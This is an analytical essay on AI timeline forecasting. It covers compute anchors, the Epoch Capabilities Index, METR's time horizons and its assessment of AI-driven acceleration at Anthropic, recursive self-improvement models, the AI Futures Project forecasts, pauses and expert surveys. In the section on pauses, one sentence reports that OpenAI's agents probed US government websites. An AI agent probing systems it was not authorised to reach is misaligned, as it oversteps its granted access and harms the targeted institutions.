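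The greatest uncertainty was about how much computation would be needed. The lifetime and evolution figures are 17 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take 17 years to cross if computation grew tenfold a year and 36 years if it grew threefold. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 20 times the raw lifetime figure. GPT-4 did not transform the world, so the lowest anchor was too low without Cotra's upward adjustment. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the whole comparison is uninformative, because the compute a machine needs depends on its algorithm, which can't be inferred from biology. He pointed out that Moravec had used brain comparisons in 1988 to predict human-equivalent machines around 2010. The anchors do at least exclude some extreme views. It would be strange if developers needed more computation than evolution used, since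 evolution was not directed at producing intelligence.

Cotra's growth rates were the other weak point. From 2025 on, her three assumptions together imply that effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows about 2.5-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the actual growth at about tenfold a year. At that rate, progress that she expected to take ten years would take four.

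In August 2022 she moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. She had set a lower threshold for the AI she was forecasting, because she thought AI that automates AI research would be enough to bring about the rest. She had also come to think that models trained on short tasks might be enough. Her later forecasts use time horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in March 2026, she wrote that in January she had expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend alone had implied a little under 20 hours. Within weeks of her January forecast, METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though she did not take that number literally.

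### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks saturate too quickly for any single one to show a long trend, so the ECI joins many of them together statistically. Epoch gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a steepness *k*, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

If some models were tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. A model tested only on the new benchmark can then be compared with one tested only on the old. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

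GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra*. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later estimated the rate at 14 points a year. So growth sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since.

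Anthropic's own models have improved faster recently. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and found that its version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Naam notes that, on the public record, much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

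The index has no score that marks human level, so a forecaster has to use a mark from another measure, such as an 80% horizon of one working year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the current gain of 14 or 15 points a year means a doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's own rate. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is four hours, so reaching a working year would require nine doublings, or 45 points. That would take about three years at the current pace, until the middle of 2029, or nearly six at the pace before 2024, until the beginning of 2032.

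The agreement between Anthropic's index and METR's time horizon is better evidence than either measure alone, but the two largely share a weakness. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR's own horizon tasks are also easy to verify, so they may exaggerate it too.

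### From a level to human-level work

In 2018, language models exceeded human scores on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* used that example to argue against reading METR's chart as a prediction of AGI within five years. It argued that the chart provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. Horizons have since grown faster than the trend METR had published, which has weakened the case against those forecasts but not the argument that the chart provides little evidence about AGI.

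No task length obviously corresponds to human-level work. A working month seems too short, since people are hired for longer than that. But few employees spend a year on one indivisible task, and a year of separate one-day tasks is only a one-day horizon in METR's sense. The length people choose tends to reflect how much context they think a job requires workers to carry over, which is also at issue in the dispute about continual learning.

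Long targets are also almost impossible to check. Timing people on 30 tasks of 2,000 hours each, with four attempts per task at $100 an hour, would cost METR $24 million and take a year, during which the models' horizons would double three or four times. Horizons of that length will have to be based on estimates of how long people would take. That will make it hard to test Nguyen and Fithian's warning that difficulty may not keep rising evenly with time on the long tasks where it matters most.

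A second difficulty is that the trend covers only a few kinds of mental task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though often with poorer data. Horizons in these fields also grew exponentially, but from very different levels. A field whose horizon is 100 times shorter than software's is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years if each doubling takes 3.6 months. If its horizon also doubles more slowly, the field falls further behind every year, and the date for "all tasks" depends on that field and hardly at all on software.

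### Faster than exponential?

Some forecasters think an exponential trend underestimates how fast the horizon will grow. Going from one-week projects to two-week projects may take new planning skills, but someone who can manage a ten-year project can probably manage a twenty-year one. Later doublings would then be easier than earlier ones. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings would take about 19 months, compared with 25 at a constant rate, and the horizon would become infinite after 36 months.

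Measuring models against people at each task length, as *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* does, can produce the same result. Using METR's logistic curve for both sides, the AI falls behind people at the length *t*\* where the curves cross:

$$\log_2 t^* = \frac{\alpha_{AI} - \alpha_{human}}{\beta_{AI} - \beta_{human}}$$

If the model's β (how fast success declines with length) falls to the human value while the model remains better on short tasks, the denominator goes to zero and the crossing point goes to infinity. The model is then more reliable than people at every length, but it need not be infinitely capable. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that this had more or less happened by Claude Opus 4.5, though the trend in the slopes is noisy and became statistically significant across companies only with that model.

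However, the human curve is hard to extrapolate reliably. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, people in METR's original study failed if they ran out of time after eight hours, while the models had no time limit. The time limit therefore explains part of the human decline on long tasks and makes the models look better by comparison.

METR's hyperbolic fit, the curve expected if doubling times shrink, did worse than the exponential in 2025. Doubling times have shortened since then, but a single step up in 2024 explains that about as well as continuous acceleration. The better argument for acceleration is that AI may speed up AI research, a cause that a trend line can't represent.

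### Chips, power, money and data

These trends depend on inputs that have also grown exponentially. According to *METR Time Horizons*, training compute historically grew three- to fourfold a year, and time horizons grew at about the same rate until the recent acceleration.

Money looks like the firmest limit. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. At that growth rate, they would invest $7.1 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of what the American economy now produces in a year. Spending growth must therefore slow before then, unless AI revenue grows enough to show that the technology has transformed the economy.

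Electricity and chips limit how fast companies can spend. In a 2024 study, Epoch concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power supply and chip production were the tightest constraints. In September 2026, Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If the record doubled every year, one site would need 15 gigawatts in 2030, about the output of fifteen large nuclear reactors. Developers can, however, spread a run over several sites. Chip supply was still growing quickly in 2026. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue from May to July was 106% higher than a year earlier, though revenue also reflects prices. New chip factories take years to build.

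Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032. Llama 3 had already used a twentieth of it. Reinforcement learning gets around this limit, as long as somebody supplies tasks that can be scored reliably.

The argument that progress will slow rests mainly on reinforcement learning. A developer that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that share fiftyfold, to half the total, without buying more chips. If the amount grows tenfold a year, this takes about 20 months. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole compute budget. Ord has a similar concern about inference, the computing a model uses while it answers. He believes that letting models think for longer produced most of the recent gains. If so, *METR Time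 Horizons* predicts that progress will soon return to its pace before 2024.

METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR changed its view of the obstacles several times during the evaluation and had little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. If that is right, a shortage of chips would slow progress less than the older trend suggests, though researchers still need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

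A slowdown would delay distant targets more than near ones. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months until the end of 2027, when they reach about 750 hours, and every seven months after that. They would reach a working year in November 2028 instead of June 2028, a delay of only five months. They would reach the 80,000-hour career in December 2031 instead of January 2030, a delay of almost two years.

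## Forecasting with AI that speeds up AI research

AI models now write code for their successors and help analyse experiments, so the pace of research may depend on how good the models are. Extending a past trend line doesn't account for this. If each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner, progress will be faster than the trend line predicts. Two obstacles work against this acceleration: new ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and testing ideas requires computer chips.

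Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that people use the phrase loosely. Some apply it to any technology that helps to improve itself, which includes almost every technology since the first tools, while others reserve it for AI that builds its successor with no human help. Cunningham and colleagues also show that this feedback might not lead to an "intelligence explosion". The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that one would unquestionably follow, because a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines.

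### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles whenever developers find a way to reach the same ability with half the training compute. Let *R* stand for research effort, which combines people, AI assistance and the compute used for experiments. A standard growth equation from economics is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

The constant *k* only sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much discovery speeds up with extra effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *kR*<sup>λ</sup>/*A*<sup>β</sup>. If effort stays the same, this rate falls as *A* rises. Economists have found this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research.

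Now suppose that better algorithms produce better AI assistants, so that *R* grows in proportion to *A*<sup>φ</sup>. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>λφ−β</sup>, and progress accelerates without any new people or chips if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\varphi > 1$$

If the left side is below 1, growth slows down unless companies keep adding people and chips.

For example, let λ and β both equal 1, and let the first doubling of efficiency take six months. If φ is 0.6, that doubling raises research effort by 52%, which isn't enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and the next doubling takes 7.9 months. If φ is 1.2, effort rises by 130%, the next doubling takes 5.2 months, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before, until efficiency becomes infinite after 46 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so φ would have to fall at some point, but a forecaster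 can't use the equation to work out when.

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate whether the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would sustain itself or fade. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year while research inputs also tripled, which makes λ/β equal to 1. In Epoch's data, tripling efficiency adds about seven ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which requires roughly 15% more research productivity per point. They estimated the actual gain at around 9% per point, based on what engineers have reported since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points would a little less than double research effort, and the loop would fade.

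The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The tripling comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs still tripled, that rate would lower the requirement to about 7% per point, and 9% would be enough. But another figure they cite could mean a higher requirement. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs as a whole are growing much faster than threefold, researchers are getting less from each unit of effort, and the requirement is higher than 15%. The 9% also relies on engineers' own estimates of their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and say the feedback has been getting stronger, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining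 acceleration soon.

### Where the loop could get stuck

The supply of chips for experiments constrains how much AI can speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of its products, and the rest into experiments and other training. An AI that proposes ten times as many experiments won't speed up research tenfold if the company can run only twice as many. It could still help by choosing better experiments or by testing ideas on smaller models. Nobody has measured well how far good ideas can replace chips, and the one study Cunningham and colleagues cite on this was inconclusive.

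AI may also speed up some parts of the work much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, because the other process costs as much as before. Some parts can also improve only up to a limit. If the low-level programs that run a model's calculations already use 50% of a chip's capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the part of the work that has lagged behind limits it.

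Judgement may be the part of research that AI does not speed up. The OpenAI researchers who valued coding agents so highly also complained that the agents lacked research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. If people still have to make those choices, adding more AI labour helps less and less.

Even a self-sustaining loop may not lead to human-level cognition in every area. Improving an algorithm is mostly work whose results can be checked quickly and exactly, as in mathematics and coding. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in which AI rapidly gets better at this kind of work while the abilities that matter to the wider economy improve much more slowly, perhaps for lack of data. AI research could then be almost fully automated while robots still can't load a washing machine.

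Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, and this slower loop can relieve some of these shortages. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. However, investors still fund most of the companies' spending, so it depends on expectations as well as on what the models can do.

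### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on AI speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. The Indian Express reports that the data covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

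METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this mainly on the 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate of Anthropic's version of the ECI. The interval around that estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only statistical error. Given other uncertainties, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

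Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies may have tuned their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic did. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

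Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out. Anthropic's own estimate, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, had been 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's was higher because it included newer models. Outsiders can't test the unreleased models, so they can't tell from the public record whether Anthropic's progress jumped once or has been faster ever since.

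METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The people it interviewed described AI mainly as an assistant rather than a replacement for researchers.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures when asked about themselves. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, double the figure reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey's sample size and framing, and cited its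 own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and give competitors a roadmap for going faster. This reason is plausible, but it would apply equally if the hidden evidence were weak. METR says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

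Anthropic's public risk report in August was slightly more reassuring than the private version. In the public report, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly exceed that factor. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

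### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A rate of 1.9 is the old rate plus an extra 0.9. If AI caused 80% of the extra, the rate with AI's contribution alone would be

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give the rounded figure of 1.7 and base their new forecasts largely on it. The same step gives very different results from other figures that METR's work allows.

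| Overall rate | AI's share of the extra | Rate from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.6 |

The calculation also combines figures for different periods. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80% is a guess about October 2026. If AI's contribution grew during the year, as METR believes, the current rate could be above the average.

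If the 1.7 figure is right, it implies a larger speed-up in the work that AI assists, because that work produces only part of AI progress. Suppose half of the improvement on the index comes from larger training runs, which continue at their old pace, and half from better algorithms. Algorithmic progress would then have to run 2.4 times as fast to raise the total to 1.72. If the shortage of chips means that doubling the researchers' output speeds up algorithmic progress by only 41%, their output would have to rise about sixfold. The even split and the 41% are made up, but the example shows how a company whose staff report enormous personal gains can have an overall speed-up of less than two.

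### From the loop to a date

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that has forecast when this feedback loop will happen. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI automates coding during 2027, speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent (far better than people at almost everything) before the end of that year. Kokotajlo later said the group's forecasts were later than 2027 even when it published the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

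The group's forecasts now focus on three milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough at research as a whole that the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the only one of the three close to the usual meaning of AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

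The AI Futures Model simulates the growth of effective compute, including the speedup as AI takes over more of the research. Its developers first estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, using three "anchors". The original anchor is METR's time horizon. The developers say that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people strongly disagree about how fast the time horizon trend will bend upwards.

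Its favourite anchor is now uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain a simple version. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now *U*<sub>0</sub>, the remainder doubles every *d* months and an Automated Coder requires an uplift of *U*\*, the wait is

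$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}$$

In August, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the target at 20. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the target would be reached in May 2028.

The current uplift matters more here than the starting horizon did in the METR extrapolation, because estimates of it vary so much. In a February 2026 study, METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, while starting from 4, the average in Anthropic's April staff survey, moves it to September 2027.

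Kokotajlo's doubling time is also partly a judgement. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model at the end of that period gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because researchers he respects thought growth was slower. If employees always exaggerate uplift by the same proportion, the measured growth rate is still roughly right once uplift is large, but if they exaggerate more as enthusiasm spreads, the forecast date will be too early.

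The last anchor uses AI companies' revenue. All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the same improvements in coding agents drive horizons, uplift and revenue, and the forecaster chooses what level of each is required for the Automated Coder.

The group's forecast dates have moved a long way, both earlier and later. The December 2025 figures come from 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, and the April figures come from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

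| Update | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Model's representative date: May 2031 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All forecasters: likely during 2027 |

The last row is a bigger change than it appears, because its milestone is harder than the one in the rows above. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. The ranges around the August medians were also very wide, with Lifland's 10th percentile for the Automated Coder at June 2027 and his 90th at October 2070.

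New data, including METR's new tasks and its results for Claude Opus 4.6, explain part of the April change. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

### The November forecast

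After METR's report, the group estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation of Anthropic's research tasks keeps growing | Late 2027 |
| Each ECI point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
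| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software progress can sustain itself | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

The group got the February date by running many simulated futures with different assumptions and keeping only those in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of futures had reached that level. Filtering this way treats the 1.7 as an exact measurement, although METR called its estimate of AI's share a guess. A forecaster who starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is at least 1.7, and who considers METR's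 findings five times as likely if that is true as if it is false, would raise the chance to only 17%. If the findings were 20 times as likely, the chance would be 45%. The surprise could also mean that the model was wrong, and the group is still trying to work out why it didn't expect such a result.

In the typical run that survives the filter, AI's research taste had already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI researchers' complaints or with METR's finding, published ten days after the forecast, that none of the models' designs for new evaluations were useful. McCandlish, summarizing METR's work, also says that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

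Lifland and colleagues can reply that most of their methods don't need the filter. Extrapolating the recent rate of progress, with no further help from automation, still gives a date of 2027. For the same reason, the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining does not refute the forecast. AI could reach the level of the best researchers at today's pace, with people and chips still being added, and the loop might become self-sustaining only afterwards. But extrapolating progress in research taste requires measuring it, and testers find taste the hardest ability to measure.

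### Is it AI, or is it money?

The economists Imas and Garicano point to spending and other inputs as an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that training compute didn't cause it, but that answers only part of their argument, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data, staff and running its own models.

Spending on internal models makes the two explanations overlap. If Anthropic pays for ten times as many hours of Claude's work, an economist can correctly record a rise in inputs, and METR can correctly record a contribution from AI. For a forecast, it matters whether that contribution can keep growing. Better models can make each hour of AI work more productive, but chips and money limit how many more hours a company can buy.

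OpenAI also uses its agents heavily in research, but its internal rate on the ECI is 16.4 points a year, only about 9 to 17% above the 14 to 15 points that Epoch finds for the public frontier. If AI assistance had nearly doubled progress everywhere, OpenAI's rate should be much higher. Possible explanations are that Anthropic's methods or internal models are ahead, or that OpenAI interrupted some of its training in 2026, which would lower its rate. Naam's simpler explanation is that much of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with the frontier, which is consistent with METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers.

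*METR Time Horizons* instead attributes the pace to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning and expects it to drop when that growth ends. Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's report because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Gary Marcus objected to the whole exercise, comparing *AI 2027* to a Netflix thriller and calling its narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", as The Independent reported. That may be a fair response to the story, but it doesn't address the equation or its inputs. 一色 makes a more specific criticism, that the old model relied too heavily on the theory that progress would accelerate without limit as AI improved AI. The December 2025 version added detail on power shortages, data centre delays and chip supply, and its forecast dates became about four years later. Evidence since then has made them earlier again. *Grading AI 2027's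 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was slower than in the scenario, yet a speed-up of 1.7 from AI would be five months ahead of it. Either AI at a given level of ability contributes more to research than it does in the scenario, or the 1.7 figure is too high.

Mowshowitz finds the group's change of mind broadly correct, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without any slowdown. He also warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the dates dramatically. In the earlier worked example, raising φ from 0.6 to 1.2 changes the result from doublings that take longer and longer to a curve that goes to infinity in under four years. Published estimates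 of algorithmic progress differ too much to tell which is closer to the truth.

### What pauses do to the forecasts

Since mid-2026, the assumption that nobody slows down has become harder to rely on. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after its agents probed US government websites. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

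These steps have so far delayed progress by weeks or months at most. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic finished training one of its unreleased models in September or October, around the time of Amodei's call or after it. A two-week stop moves a forecast by about two weeks, and a year at half speed would move it by six months.

A longer pause might delay progress by less time than the pause lasts, because companies could keep installing chips during it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. After six months without training, a company whose stock grew at that rate would resume with 1.8 times as many chips, and could use them to make up some of the lost time. A limit on the number of chips would avoid this problem.

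Withholding a product also leaves the loop intact if the company's own researchers keep using the model, so breaking the loop would require taking the model away from them. By METR's figures, removing AI's contribution would lower Anthropic's pace from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.2 times, even if the company trained as many models as before. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the evidence shows that the company has crossed it. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands.

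A forecast that assumes no slowdown therefore predicts only what will happen if there isn't one. Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with a serious one, and the chance of a serious slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Someone could accept everything that Lifland and colleagues say about the technology and still think a Superhuman AI Researcher probably won't arrive in 2027.

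Recent trends also include the effects of past pauses. If OpenAI's 16.4 points a year covers months when the company had stopped some of its training, its pace without interruptions would be higher. A forecaster who extends that rate already assumes similar interruptions, so adding a delay for them would count them twice.

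## Forecasting by asking experts and forecasters

A forecaster can ask many informed people for a date and combine their answers, instead of extending a trend or modelling the research process. Researchers who publish at the main AI conferences give a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, gives 2050 for AGI, while Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The dates differ partly because the questions were worded differently and answered at different times, but these groups also disagree about what will happen once AI has mastered software.

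### From many answers to one date

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. It invites every author it can reach from a set of leading conferences and journals. In 2023 it offered $50 for answering and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". According to its *FAQ*, the vague invitation is meant to stop people who worry about AI from replying more often than others.

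Respondents who get the question about high-level machine intelligence see one of two versions, chosen at random. In the fixed-probability version, they name the years by which it will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. In the fixed-year version, they give the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions measure the same belief, but AI Impacts found in its first survey that the fixed-year version consistently produces later dates.

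Three points are not a full forecast, so AI Impacts draws a smooth curve through them. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on LessWrong, it fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers and then averages the curves, of which there were 1,714 in 2023:

$$F_i(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k_i)}\int_0^{t/\theta_i}x^{k_i-1}e^{-x}\,dx \qquad\qquad \bar F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t)$$

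Here *F<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that the machines arrive within *t* years, *k* sets the shape of the curve, and θ sets its time scale. The published date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

That year can differ from the middle respondent's answer. Suppose three people have the simplest gamma curve (*k* = 1) and put the 50% point at 10, 20 and 200 years from now. The average curve reaches 50% after about 25 years. If the third person said 2,000 years instead of 200, the result would move by only three more years, so a few extreme sceptics have little effect on the date. But every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so none can represent the view that such machines may never exist.

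### Four surveys of AI researchers

The 2016 results appeared in Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024. The figures for that survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio.

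| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task hardly changed for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a separate survey from late 2019 that also gave 2060. That survey included some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date moved 12 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that period, and AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six.

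All these dates assume that nothing major disrupts science. Grace (2022) notes in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that respondents were told to assume this, so even a researcher who expects a war or a long pause in AI development should answer as if neither will happen.

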